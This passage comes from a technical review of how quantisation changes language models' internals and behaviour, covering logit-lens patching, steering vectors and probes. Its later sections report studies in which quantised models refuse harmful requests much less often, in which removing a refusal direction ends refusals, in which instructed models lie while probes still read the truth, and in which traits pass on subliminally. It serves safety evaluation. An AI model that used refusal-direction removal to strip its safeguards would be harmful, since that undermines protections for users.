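Zhou and colleagues use these results to distinguish two ways in which quantisation makes a model fail. In signal degradation, the model still computes in much the same way, but accumulated errors weaken the right answer until the model ranks another word above it. In computation collapse, attention and the MLPs stop working properly and the information is lost in the early layers.

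The paper uses the 4-bit model as its example of degradation and the 2-bit model as its example of collapse, but it doesn't tie either mode to a particular bit-width. Degradation can still be severe, as it is in the 3-bit model. That model's activations partly keep their main directions, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is only 10.2%, compared with 56.8% at full precision and 51.3% at 4 bits.

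If the 4-bit signal is only weak, strengthening it should bring the lost facts back. To find where the damage starts, Zhou and colleagues first rounded the layers to 4 bits one after another from the bottom up. Accuracy on the lost facts fell sharply after only a few layers were rounded in Llama and Mistral, but declined steadily in Qwen and Gemma.

They therefore kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at 8 bits, which raises Llama's average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen and Gemma, they gave more bits to weights whose distribution has many extreme values. They then found the layer at which the logit lens gives the most confident prediction and multiplied that layer's logits by a factor $\alpha$. The scaling can change the answer only if the model combines the boosted logits with its later ones, because multiplying all logits by the same number doesn't change their order.

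| Model | 4-bit model | With extra bits | With extra bits and amplification | Factor $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 67.9% | 75.2% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 66.9% | 81.3% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 40.2% | 79.9% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 33.9% | 64.1% | 2 |

The starting value is 0% because the test includes only facts that the 4-bit model gets wrong, so almost any change to the model would restore some of them. Replacing GPTQ with AWQ, which isn't a repair, restored 28.2% in Llama. That is a fairer baseline than 0% for the 67.9%, and the gain from the extra bits is still large by comparison.

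The gain from amplification is less certain. The factor ranges from 2 to 9, and if the researchers picked the best value for each model on the same facts, the results overstate the gain. They also don't report how repair affects the facts that the 4-bit model already got right. In Llama, amplification restores about 154 more facts than extra bits alone. If it also caused errors on 3% of the other 5,661, there would be no net gain.

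Neither repair worked at 2 bits, and neither did EoRA, which adds a small correction to the quantised weights without retraining the model. The damage at 2 bits also begins in the earliest layers. Rounding only the first layer of Llama to 2 bits, with the other 31 at full precision, reduced accuracy from 100% to 65.5% on facts the model still recalls at 4 bits and to 15.0% on facts it doesn't. Rounding the first six layers to 2 bits reduced accuracy to 2.5% and 0.4%, respectively.

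Zhou and colleagues add that no part of the model remains robust at 2 bits, but their measurements are more mixed. The model got none of the lost facts right when they rounded only the MLPs to 2 bits, but it got 48.9% right when they rounded only the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. Llama's 4-bit model shows the same order, with 38.0% right after rounding only the MLPs and 89.7% after rounding only the queries and keys. The wide spread of attention in the full 2-bit model may therefore come largely from bad inputs rather than from rounding the attention weights.

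### Damaged inputs or damaged weights

Researchers can restore either a component's inputs or its weights, but not both at once, to tell whether the signal is weaker or the component responds to it less strongly.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, ran this test at 3 bits. They measured perplexity on the tenth of web documents where quantisation did the most harm. They then copied activations from the full-precision model into the upper half of the 3-bit model's layers. The table gives the results for models quantised with AWQ.

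| Activations copied from the full-precision model | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.68 | 5.25 |
| Attention outputs | 9.27 | 4.73 |
| MLP gate outputs | 6.42 | 2.94 |
| Whole MLP outputs | 5.95 | 2.73 |
| Full-precision model, for comparison | 5.62 | 2.66 |

Copying the gate outputs removes most of the damage, much more than copying the attention outputs does. Copying whole MLP outputs works very well, as expected, because it replaces a large part of what the upper layers write to the residual stream.

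Chang and colleagues then tested the gates' inputs and weights separately in an 8-billion-parameter Llama3 model quantised to 3 bits with NormalFloat, the family of formats that includes NF4. The model's perplexity on these documents was 11.02. Giving the 3-bit gates full-precision inputs reduced it to 6.53, while giving them full-precision weights instead reduced it only to 10.45. The gates therefore still work well with 3-bit weights, and most of the damage comes from the activations that reach them.

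This fits what Zhou and colleagues found by patching at 4 bits. The logit lens shows the right answer weakening inside the model, and the later layers respond when the researchers restore it. In terms of the toy model, the feature $x$ shrinks or a rival grows, while the gain $g$ stays roughly the same. The lost facts are therefore not good evidence of a dissociation.

A retrained probe might nevertheless suggest a dissociation on these facts, because its accuracy can hide a weakened feature.

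At 2 bits, the model's layers fail even on good inputs, which is strong evidence that it can no longer use its activations. But a dissociation also requires that information in the activations remain as decodable as before, which the logit lens can't establish. To test this, researchers could train a probe on the 2-bit model's own activations at the last subject token, for example to predict a country's continent. If the probe worked, the model would contain decodable facts that it can't state. The failure still wouldn't be specific to those facts, since the model fails at nearly everything else.

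Chang and colleagues did not try to locate the errors below 3 bits, because perplexity there exceeded 1,000 and accuracy on common-sense questions was close to chance.

### Where the damage starts

Patching shows which states an answer depends on, but it doesn't necessarily show which layers need more bits, because a layer can be essential to the computation and still tolerate rounding well. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compared patching results with the effect of adding bits in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. Activation patching identified the MLPs in the first and last layers as important, but raising those two layers from 4 to 8 bits recovered 13% or less of the accuracy gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit models in six of the nine.

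They also raised the precision of each layer separately. In Llama-3-8B, the second layer helped most and recovered 43.7% of the gap, which fits the early-layer damage that Zhou and colleagues found in a closely related model. In Mistral-7B, the last layer helped most (50.9%), whereas Zhou and colleagues had traced the damage to the first few layers. The results also differ for Qwen3-8B, where three early layers recovered the entire gap for Hu and Ramachandran but Zhou and colleagues saw a steady decline across all layers.

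The rounding methods may explain the disagreement. Hu and Ramachandran used round-to-nearest with one scale per weight row, which is much coarser than GPTQ with groups of 128. Switching to groups of 128 while keeping round-to-nearest closed 78.8% of the gap for Llama-3-8B, compared with 44.7% when they gave the same amount of memory to its best layers. Smaller groups worked better in all eight models where the comparison was possible. The location of the damage therefore seems to depend on the quantisation method as well as the model, and Llama's early bottleneck may not generalise.

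*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) finds that quantisation reduces the number of MLP neurons that contribute strongly to recalling a fact in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, with the largest reductions in the last layers. The study scores each neuron's contribution and counts the neurons that pass a threshold, set at the lowest score among the top 300 neurons in the full-precision model.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for early damage. Late neurons receive input that has accumulated errors from all the earlier layers, so their contributions can fall even if their own weights are accurate. Chang and colleagues tested this directly in a 3-bit version of Mistral-Nemo-12B. Restoring the weights of seven late layers to 16 bits reduced perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model. The damage may therefore begin in earlier layers and become visible only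 in the last ones.

### Counting the neurons that contribute

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also studied neuron contributions but found no drastic change at 8 or 4 bits. They scored neurons on yes/no reading questions using integrated gradients, a method that moves an input gradually from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up how sensitive the output is to each neuron along the way. They called a neuron salient if its score was more than 0.7 times the highest score in its layer. The table gives the number of neurons that were salient for at least one question, summed over the first, middle and last layers. The 4-bit models use NF4.

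| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 974 | 1,135 | 1,166 | +20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,281 | 1,317 | 1,371 | +7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | +5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | −25% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that quantisation makes small models spread their decisions over more neurons and some larger ones over fewer. The pattern is weak, since it rests on five models and Llama-2-7B is an exception. Some large changes also don't show up in the totals. In Mistral's first layer, the number of salient neurons fell from 513 to 142. The share of dead neurons, whose activation stays close to zero on all inputs, hardly changed in any model.

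A stable count of salient neurons doesn't show that causal use is stable, because the threshold is relative to the highest score. Suppose three neurons have scores of 10, 8 and 2, so that two of them are salient. If quantisation halves every score, two are still salient. If it changes the scores to 2, 8 and 10, the count is still two, although a different neuron now matters most. *Through a Compressed Lens*, by contrast, keeps the full-precision threshold for the quantised model, so a general drop in scores lowers its count. This may be one reason the two studies reach different conclusions.

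Integrated gradients estimate contributions from gradients within each model, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed activations and observed the effect on the answer. Their overlap measure checks whether the same neurons are active, and in Llama-3.1-8B most of them still are at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad did not test 3 or 2 bits, so their result does not cover the range in which that overlap disappears.

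## Steering quantised models

If steering a quantised model shifts its output as intended, the later layers still respond to the added direction. In the toy model, adding 3 to $x$ raises the margin by $3g$, so steering measures the gain $g$, which quantisation might reduce.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction. If $x$ stays near zero on every real text, adding 3 to it can still raise the margin, even though the feature never changes the model's answer on those texts. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) also cites work by Venkatesh and Kurapath in which different vectors steered a model almost identically, so a vector that works may not be the one the model uses.

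Steering also tests some parts of the later layers more than others. An attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores while steering refusals in three model families, and performance dropped by only 8.83%. The steering vector therefore acts mostly through what the heads copy. Quantisation could disturb where a model attends and still leave most of the steering effect in place.

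### Old directions and new ones

Testing whether an old direction still works on the quantised model does not show whether a newly extracted one works as well as the original did. Suppose rounding the early layers turns a feature's direction by 60 degrees, while the later layers still respond to the old one. The old vector then keeps its full effect, but the new vector has only half of it, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The rotation Varshney measured for the refusal direction at 4 bits is far too small to cause such a gap.

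The two main studies steer with difference-in-means vectors, at 8 bits and with NF4. Neither study tests steering at 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues found that later layers fail even on good input. Duan measured changes in SAE features but left testing whether they affect steering to future work.

### Sentiment at matched effect

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted a new vector from every version of a model. They steered the sentiment of replies from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by adding the vector at one middle layer, and a separate classifier rated the replies. Testing each model at three precisions, with five repetitions on fresh samples, gave 45 cells, each with its own dose-response curve of effect against steering strength $\alpha$. They also measured the length of the model's reasoning in another 60 cells, which included a fourth model,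 Gemma-2-9B. They left Gemma out of the sentiment test because it needs strengths about ten times larger.

Comparing all versions at the same $\alpha$ would mix up how strongly a vector acts and how much it harms the model. Bhandari and Wade therefore compared them at the same effect. They took half of the largest sentiment change in the full-precision model as the target, or 40% or 30% if reaching half cost too much accuracy. For each version they found the strength $\alpha^*$ that reaches the target, and defined the capability cost as

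$$\text{cost} = \text{accuracy}(0) - \text{accuracy}(\alpha^*)$$

on 200 GSM8K maths problems. If a model solves 90% unsteered and 86% at $\alpha^*$, the cost is 4 percentage points. They had planned to use MMLU, but its answers come from a single pass through the model, so the vector acted only once and accuracy stayed flat at every strength.

The required steering strengths are the most direct evidence about causal use. Steering the quantised models took between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision $\alpha^*$, with no consistent increase or decrease. If the response is roughly linear, the gain was between 0.89 and 1.35 times its original value. If the gain had fallen to a fifth, as in the toy model, steering would have taken five times the strength. However, Bhandari and Wade scaled every vector to the same length, so the test can't detect whether the quantised model writes a feature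 more weakly.

At full precision, steering lowered scores by between 2 and 5 points. The table shows how much this drop changed after quantisation, with 90% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that the drop was larger in the quantised model.

| Model | 8 bits | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
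| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade combined the five repetitions for each model, then pooled the models with a random-effects analysis, which gives more weight to precise estimates and allows the true difference to vary between models. They had decided in advance to call two results equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled 8-bit result meets this criterion, although no single model does. The pooled NF4 result is inconclusive, and pooling makes little sense there because about 81% of the variation between models reflects real disagreement rather than sampling noise, well above the preset limit of 50%. They present the analysis as descriptive because it has three combinations of model and behaviour instead of the planned twelve.

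Mistral accounts for the disagreement. NF4 reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1% before any steering, and Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering then had less accuracy to remove. That can't be the whole explanation. If steering lowered accuracy by at most 5 points at full precision and by 8 points less with NF4, it must have raised the NF4 model's accuracy by about 3 points. Having less accuracy to lose can't explain a gain, so either steering helped slightly or the result is partly due to chance.

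The researchers say their 8-bit method rounds only the weights. Makarov used the same software library and notes that its 8-bit mode also rounds activations to 8 bits for most of the multiplication. If so, steering still worked under slightly more rounding than they claim.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

For the length test, Bhandari and Wade built the vector from pairs of verbose and terse answers. They counted an output as a failure if it became repetitive or hadn't ended after 2,048 tokens, and took the median length of the rest.

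Lengthening works gradually at first, with Qwen's median length rising from 203 to 258 tokens as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 40. At higher strengths the outputs grow towards the limit, and eventually none ends properly. Shortening has hardly any gradual range. The models shorten their reasoning by at most 12% to 30%, and slightly stronger steering makes them stop immediately and produce nothing. This difference is the failure asymmetry in the paper's title.

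| Model | Norm of the residual stream | Strengths with few failures | Highest such strength divided by the norm | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.85 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 | 12% |

The norm is the length of the activation vector at the steered layer. The highest usable strengths differ between models by a factor of 50, but by a factor of only about 6 after dividing by the norm. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers an NF4 model, recommends reporting the ratio of strength to norm for this reason. It also claims that NF4 increases the norm from about 50 to about 430. Bhandari and Wade's results don't support that as a general rule. A ninefold increase would have been obvious when they adjusted their sentiment strengths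 for the norm, but the range changed only from 0.74–1.12 to 0.76–1.15.

The curves had much the same shape at all three precisions, and the models collapsed at about the same steering strengths. With only about ten prompts per strength, though, the test would miss a small shift.

Matching steering strengths by effect failed for output length. The rule sets the target halfway between the unsteered length and the length farthest from it. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens unsteered, at most 260 when steered to write more, and 0 once it collapses. The farthest length is 0, so the target is 100. Steering for longer output can reach 100 only while the model is collapsing, so the measured damage is from the collapse. Bhandari and Wade fixed the rule by excluding strengths at which more than 10% of outputs fail. In this example, the farthest length is then 260 and the target is 230.

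With this repair, steering lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.3 points in the full-precision models. In 8-bit Llama it lowered accuracy by 23.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 32.7 across repetitions. The researchers also had to interpolate accuracy at the new targets from measurements around the old ones. They make no firm claim about how much accuracy is lost by steering length, and the Llama figure is too noisy to show that quantisation makes steering more harmful.

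### Reusing a full-precision vector

Bhandari and Wade found cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 between the 8-bit and full-precision vectors, and of 0.945 to 0.990 between the NF4 and full-precision vectors. Even at 0.945, a full-precision vector would lose only 5.5% of its steering strength if the quantised model's later layers responded to the new direction instead of the original one. Bhandari and Wade didn't apply the full-precision vectors to the quantised models, but Makarov did.

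Makarov's preprint studies how to make text from Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B less toxic at 16 bits, 8 bits and NF4. It mainly tests whether pushing different tokens in different directions works better than using a single difference-in-means vector. The method clusters the activations of toxic and non-toxic comments separately, then pairs the two sets of clusters by optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance the activations move. In practice, the pairing is slightly blurred. The method then shifts each token's activation by a weighted mixture of the clusters' moves, giving most weight to the nearest clusters.

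For example, suppose 75% of toxic activations lie around (2, 0) and 25% around (0, 6), while 75% of non-toxic ones lie around (0, 0) and 25% around (0, 2). The best pairing moves the large toxic cluster by (−2, 0) and the small one by (0, −4). A single vector moves every token by the difference between the overall means, (−1.5, −1), which is also the average of the two moves weighted by cluster size. Makarov proves that this equality holds for any pairing that respects the cluster sizes, so the clustered method can differ from a single vector only if a token's weights differ from those sizes.

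The version that differed most used 32 clusters. On 3,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text, it reduced toxicity more than the single vector did at the same strength.

| Version of the model | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39% less | 61% less |
| 8 bits, with full-precision vectors | 29% less | 60% less |
| NF4, with full-precision vectors | 46% less | 56% less |
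| NF4, with new vectors | 36% less | 57% less |

The advantage over the single vector remains after quantisation, but its cause is unclear. At full precision, a nearly constant steering adjustment built from the same clusters also beat the single vector by about 30%. On Gemma, the advantage held under only one of two other toxicity classifiers.

Makarov doesn't report how much toxicity the single vector removed from the quantised models, but a range can be calculated from the other figures. The clustered method removed 88% to 92% of each quantised model's toxicity, leaving 8% to 12%. On Gemma at 8 bits, the toxicity it left was 71% of what the single vector left, so the single vector left between 11% and 17%. The same calculation for every row gives a range of 78% to 89% removed by the single vector on Gemma and 70% to 82% on Granite, compared with 85% and 76% at full precision. Quantisation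 therefore weakened single-vector steering by at most 7 points, if at all.

Steering vectors extracted from the full-precision model also worked about as well in the quantised model as newly extracted ones. With NF4, reusing the full-precision vector never left significantly more toxicity than extracting a new one, and the 95% intervals rule out an increase of more than 14% of the remaining toxicity. For Granite, at the highest strength tested in that comparison, this is at most 0.007 on a mean toxicity score of 0.050, compared with 0.213 without steering. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.993, so there was little reason to expect a difference. Both models have about 2 billion parameters, and toxicity is the only behaviour tested.

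### When the baseline moves

NF4 raised the unsteered Granite model's toxicity by 12%, from 0.213 to about 0.239. Suppose steering brought both versions down to 0.050. Toxicity would fall by 0.163 at full precision and by 0.189 with NF4, so the vector would seem stronger with NF4, even though the steered texts would be equally toxic.

One correction divides the change by the room available for it. For an intervention meant to raise a rate, as in Varshney's steering experiment, the corrected effect is

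$$\frac{\text{rate} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 10% to 55% covers 45 of the 90 points available, and a rise from 40% to 70% covers 30 of the 60 available, so both give 0.5. An intervention meant to lower a rate can reduce it by at most the baseline, so the baseline is the divisor. Makarov calculates the share of toxicity removed this way.

But equal corrected effects don't guarantee equal causal use. Suppose every prompt has the same margin, and the rate is the probability that this margin gives. Going from 10% to 55% and going from 40% to 70% are both corrected effects of 0.5, but the first takes a push of 2.4 on the margin and the second only 1.25. A push of 2.4 from a baseline of 40% would reach 88%, a corrected effect of 0.8. The correction makes rates easier to compare, but the feature's influence on the margin could fall by almost half without changing the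 corrected effect.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, handle a moving baseline differently. They measured a preference they had trained into a model by quantising neutrally trained control models in the same way and subtracting the controls' rate from the trained model's. A random-direction control serves the same purpose in a steering experiment.

### A refusal experiment without published rates

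Varshney has tested whether refusal directions from a full-precision model still work after quantisation, but he has withheld the refusal rates. The experiment covers 250 prompts per condition, five ways of splitting the prompts into fitting and test sets, three bit-widths, four interventions and three strengths, which makes 45,000 completions. A program labelled a completion as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. Varshney plans to check these labels against 200 hand-labelled examples but has not yet done so. Some of the effects are only a few percentage points, small enough that bias in the labelling program could produce them.

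In a pilot, the model appeared to refuse 37.5% of harmless prompts. The phrase "I'm sorry" had triggered the label in 23 of the 24 flagged replies, often in a note that the passage to be summarised was missing. The prompts had lost their passages when Varshney loaded the data. After he fixed this, the rate fell to 5%. An error in this baseline rate distorts every corrected effect, because the baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

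Varshney draws two qualitative conclusions that labelling errors are unlikely to overturn. When he scaled the added vector to the length of the activation, a strength of 1 raised refusals of harmless prompts from near the baseline to near the maximum. At a strength of 4, refusals fell to zero at every bit-width and in every split. He did not measure text quality, so the model may have been producing nonsense at that strength, as in the length experiment. The pilot's average effect over strengths of 1, 2 and 4 was negative, which hid how well the vector worked at 1.

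He also found that, at every bit-width, removing the refusal direction produced a large share of the maximum possible drop in refusals of harmful prompts. Unlike adding a vector, removing the direction tests whether the model relies on it, and the result suggests that the 4-bit model still does. Without the refusal rates, we can't tell whether the 4-bit model relies on the direction less than the full-precision model does.

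## Cases where behaviour changes and the internal signal appears intact

No published study seems to have both trained probes for a feature at several bit-widths and intervened on that feature, which would be the most direct test of whether behaviour can change while the internal signal stays intact. The closest studies combine two or three of the relevant measurements, and some report that a model's behaviour changed a lot while its internal signal hardly changed. The model may have stopped using the feature, but a change elsewhere in the computation could produce the same result.

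### The refusal direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili came closest to the full test because they both compared refusal directions before and after compression and intervened on them. They compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with several methods, including AWQ and the 8-bit method LLM.int8(). In the four quantised models, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.990 to 0.996 with the original. Removing it made the models answer far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

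The direction therefore still influences refusals after quantisation, but Chhabra and Khalili did not compare the size of its effect with that in the original models. They also chose each direction for its effect on a small validation set, with 32 prompts of each kind, and appear to have measured the interventions on the same prompts. That would make the effects look larger than they are on new prompts.

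Small samples probably do not explain the high cosines. The study reports using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for each direction, although Varshney wrote that it did not give its sample size. At that size, his two estimates of the noise floor are 0.967 and 0.987, and the cosines for all four quantised models are above both.

Chhabra and Khalili don't report refusal rates for the quantised models. They rely on earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who found quantised models safer than pruned ones, and they credit the preserved direction. Their own results for pruned versions of Llama-2 make this doubtful:

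| Version of Llama-2-7B | Cosine with the original direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% |
| Pruned with Wanda, using safety-related calibration texts | 0.351 | 17% |
| Pruned by weight size | 0.337 | 60% |

The direction changed about equally in the two pruned models, but only one of them stopped refusing. The low cosine similarities to the original direction are also hard to interpret, because the pruned models' directions come from a different layer and token position.

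### Large falls in refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports the opposite pattern, in which models refuse less often even though the refusal direction remains. The single-author preprint covers 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar looked for quantised models that refused harmful requests at least 10 percentage points less often, while the quality of their ordinary answers fell by no more than 2 points. Quality was measured with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's answer with that of a reference answer.

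Nine combinations met both conditions, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. Kadadekar compared refusal directions only in the AWQ and GPTQ models, which account for seven of the ten combinations.

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
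| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

In all of them, the refusal direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the original, so rotation would weaken the feature's push by at most 3% and can't explain the loss of most refusals. Kadadekar did not measure the direction's length or intervene on it, so the feature may have shrunk or the later layers may have responded to it less.

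Some of the fall in refusals may come from how they were counted. The affected models began their refusals in more varied ways, and a search for typical refusal phrases would miss some of them. When a language model judged the replies instead, the largest change in any AWQ or GPTQ model was 56.8 points, so most of the effect remains.

The gains in BERTScore are a more serious reason for caution. Rounding the weights of a small model should not improve its answers by 8 points, so the style or format of the answers probably changed too. Kadadekar combined older tests of GGUF files, run in one program, with newer tests of AWQ and GPTQ models, run in others. If the full-precision baseline came from the older tests, differences in how the programs format a prompt could explain part of the fall.

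Kadadekar also checked whether models with lower cosines showed more change in the wording of their refusals, and found no significant relationship. But with only 11 quantised models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

### A shift common to all prompts

A difference-in-means direction can't reveal a shift that is the same for every prompt, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it. Suppose harmful prompts have an average activation of (3, 0) and harmless ones (−3, 0), and the model refuses when the first coordinate is larger than the second. If quantisation adds (0, 4) to every activation, the averages become (3, 4) and (−3, 4). The direction between them is still (6, 0), but the model now answers the typical harmful prompt. Removing the first coordinate from that prompt's activation lowers the margin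 for refusal by 3 both before and after quantisation, so the model's causal use of the direction hasn't changed either.

Quantisation seems to add such a common component. Izawa and colleagues found that their classifier recognises quantised activations by a change in direction and not only in length.

The number of answers that a shift changes depends on how many prompts lie close to the model's decision boundary. If margins are spread evenly between −1 and 1, lowering all of them by 0.2 changes 10% of the answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a related idea on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can train another model on the better ones. If quantisation adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the margin $m$ between two replies, it reverses the model's choice with probability

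$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% for a margin of half a standard deviation and 2.3% for a margin of two. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 88.9% and 100% of the reversals had margins below two standard deviations. The formula did worse for language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted reversals in 23.6% of comparisons and the actual figure was 37.6%, including many with margins of three to five standard deviations.

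*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a proposal by Wu and colleagues, based on 16 language models, that a margin $m$ becomes roughly $cm + b$ after quantisation, with $c$ usually below 1. Weaker causal use would make $c$ smaller, since every feature that contributes to the margin would count for less. This shrinking alone can't reverse a decision, because multiplying a margin by a positive number keeps its sign. A change in $b$ shifts the margin and doesn't imply weaker use. For the small decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, $c$ stays between 0.95 and 1.01, while $b$ moves from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. The linear fit also becomes much worse, so noise grows along with the shift.

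Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied shifts in refusal in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 8-bit versions' overall rates of harmful replies differed from the originals' by at most 1.2 percentage points, but single answers were less stable, and the judgement of whether a reply was harmful changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts.

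At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite ways. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, down from 45.0% at full precision. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious overall rather than better at recognising harm. In a different stress test, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0% at full precision. Kaya's own labels for a sample of replies suggest a larger increase of 19 points, but the 95% interval runs from 6 to 33.

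To test whether any error of this size would have the same effect, Kaya added other errors to the full-precision weights. Shuffled copies of the rounding error and random noise changed behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and adding half of that error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, a little over half of the full effect. A shift in the margin would produce this kind of steady response to one particular error.

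The real quantisation error also moved both models' activations along the refusal direction. But it did so even in versions whose behaviour hadn't changed, so this movement doesn't predict refusals. Kaya compared this movement with behaviour but did not intervene on the direction.

Kaya's shifts are small enough for this explanation, but Kadadekar's largest ones probably aren't. If margins are normally distributed, lowering compliance from 45.0% to 34.8% takes a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A fall of 68 points takes a shift of at least two standard deviations, which would greatly change the margin of nearly every prompt. The two studies agree on one format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, which hardly changed refusals in either.

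The direction of the change also varies between models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), refusals of safe prompts rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B at 4 bits but fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across all the models, the average rate rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%. If quantisation generally weakened the use of a refusal feature, refusals of safe prompts should mostly fall.

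A preserved refusal direction may also capture only part of what causes refusals. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a single refusal direction from full-precision models ended refusals of harmful requests in an OLMo and a Qwen model, but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Four of the seven large falls in Kadadekar's table are in Llama models, where quantisation might have damaged something that the direction doesn't capture. Probes for moral content were still 100% accurate in all three full-precision models after the removal, but they read a different feature from the removed direction.

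### True and false answers under instruction

Fu and colleagues trained probes on a quantised model. They asked models to judge simple statements as true or false, using 18 prompts that told the model to be honest, be neutral or lie. Prompts to lie often produced false answers at 16, 4 and 2 bits.

Fu and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of its 4-bit AWQ version. The statements covered six topics, such as the locations of cities, and they tested each probe on a topic that was not in its training data. In the upper layers, accuracy was close to 100% for both versions, whether the prompt asked the model to be honest or to lie. They conclude that quantised models "know" the truth internally while giving false answers.

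The full-precision model has the same gap, so quantisation did not create it. There is also no evidence that quantisation widened it, because Fu and colleagues show the results for each prompt only in charts and don't test whether prompts to lie work better on quantised models.

A false answer given on instruction isn't a sign of lost causal use, since a model may use the right answer to produce a wrong one. In the toy model, an instruction to lie could change the gain $g$ from 1 to −1. Removing the feature would then raise the margin by 3 instead of lowering it by 3. Tiwari and colleagues also instructed their model to judge statements incorrectly, and removing the truth direction still changed some of its answers.

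The feature appears to be weaker at 4 bits, though probe accuracy near 100% can hide this. Fu and colleagues also divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. The ratio was highest in the original model.

The versions whose behaviour changed most were not probed. With AWQ at 4 bits, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ left it at 93.4%. Two 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B differed even more on negated statements, with 92.0% and 49.4% correct, compared with 93.2% for the original. If a probe could still separate true from false statements in the version that scored near chance, that would be a good candidate for a dissociation between the internal signal and behaviour. Both 2-bit versions were trained further after compression, though, so rounding would not be the only possible cause.

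### A preference learned from number sequences

Masud and Shefa studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text never mentions it. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned two fresh copies of the same model, the students, on the numbers it produced. When asked for their favourite animal, the students answered "panda" with average probabilities of 53% and 56%, compared with 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences.

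Two more students learned the preference from ordinary text about pandas. The researchers stopped training these students early, once they reached about the same probability. They then quantised all the students with NF4 and with half-quadratic quantisation (HQQ), neither of which needs calibration texts. At 4 bits, the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

| Version | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
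|---|---|---|
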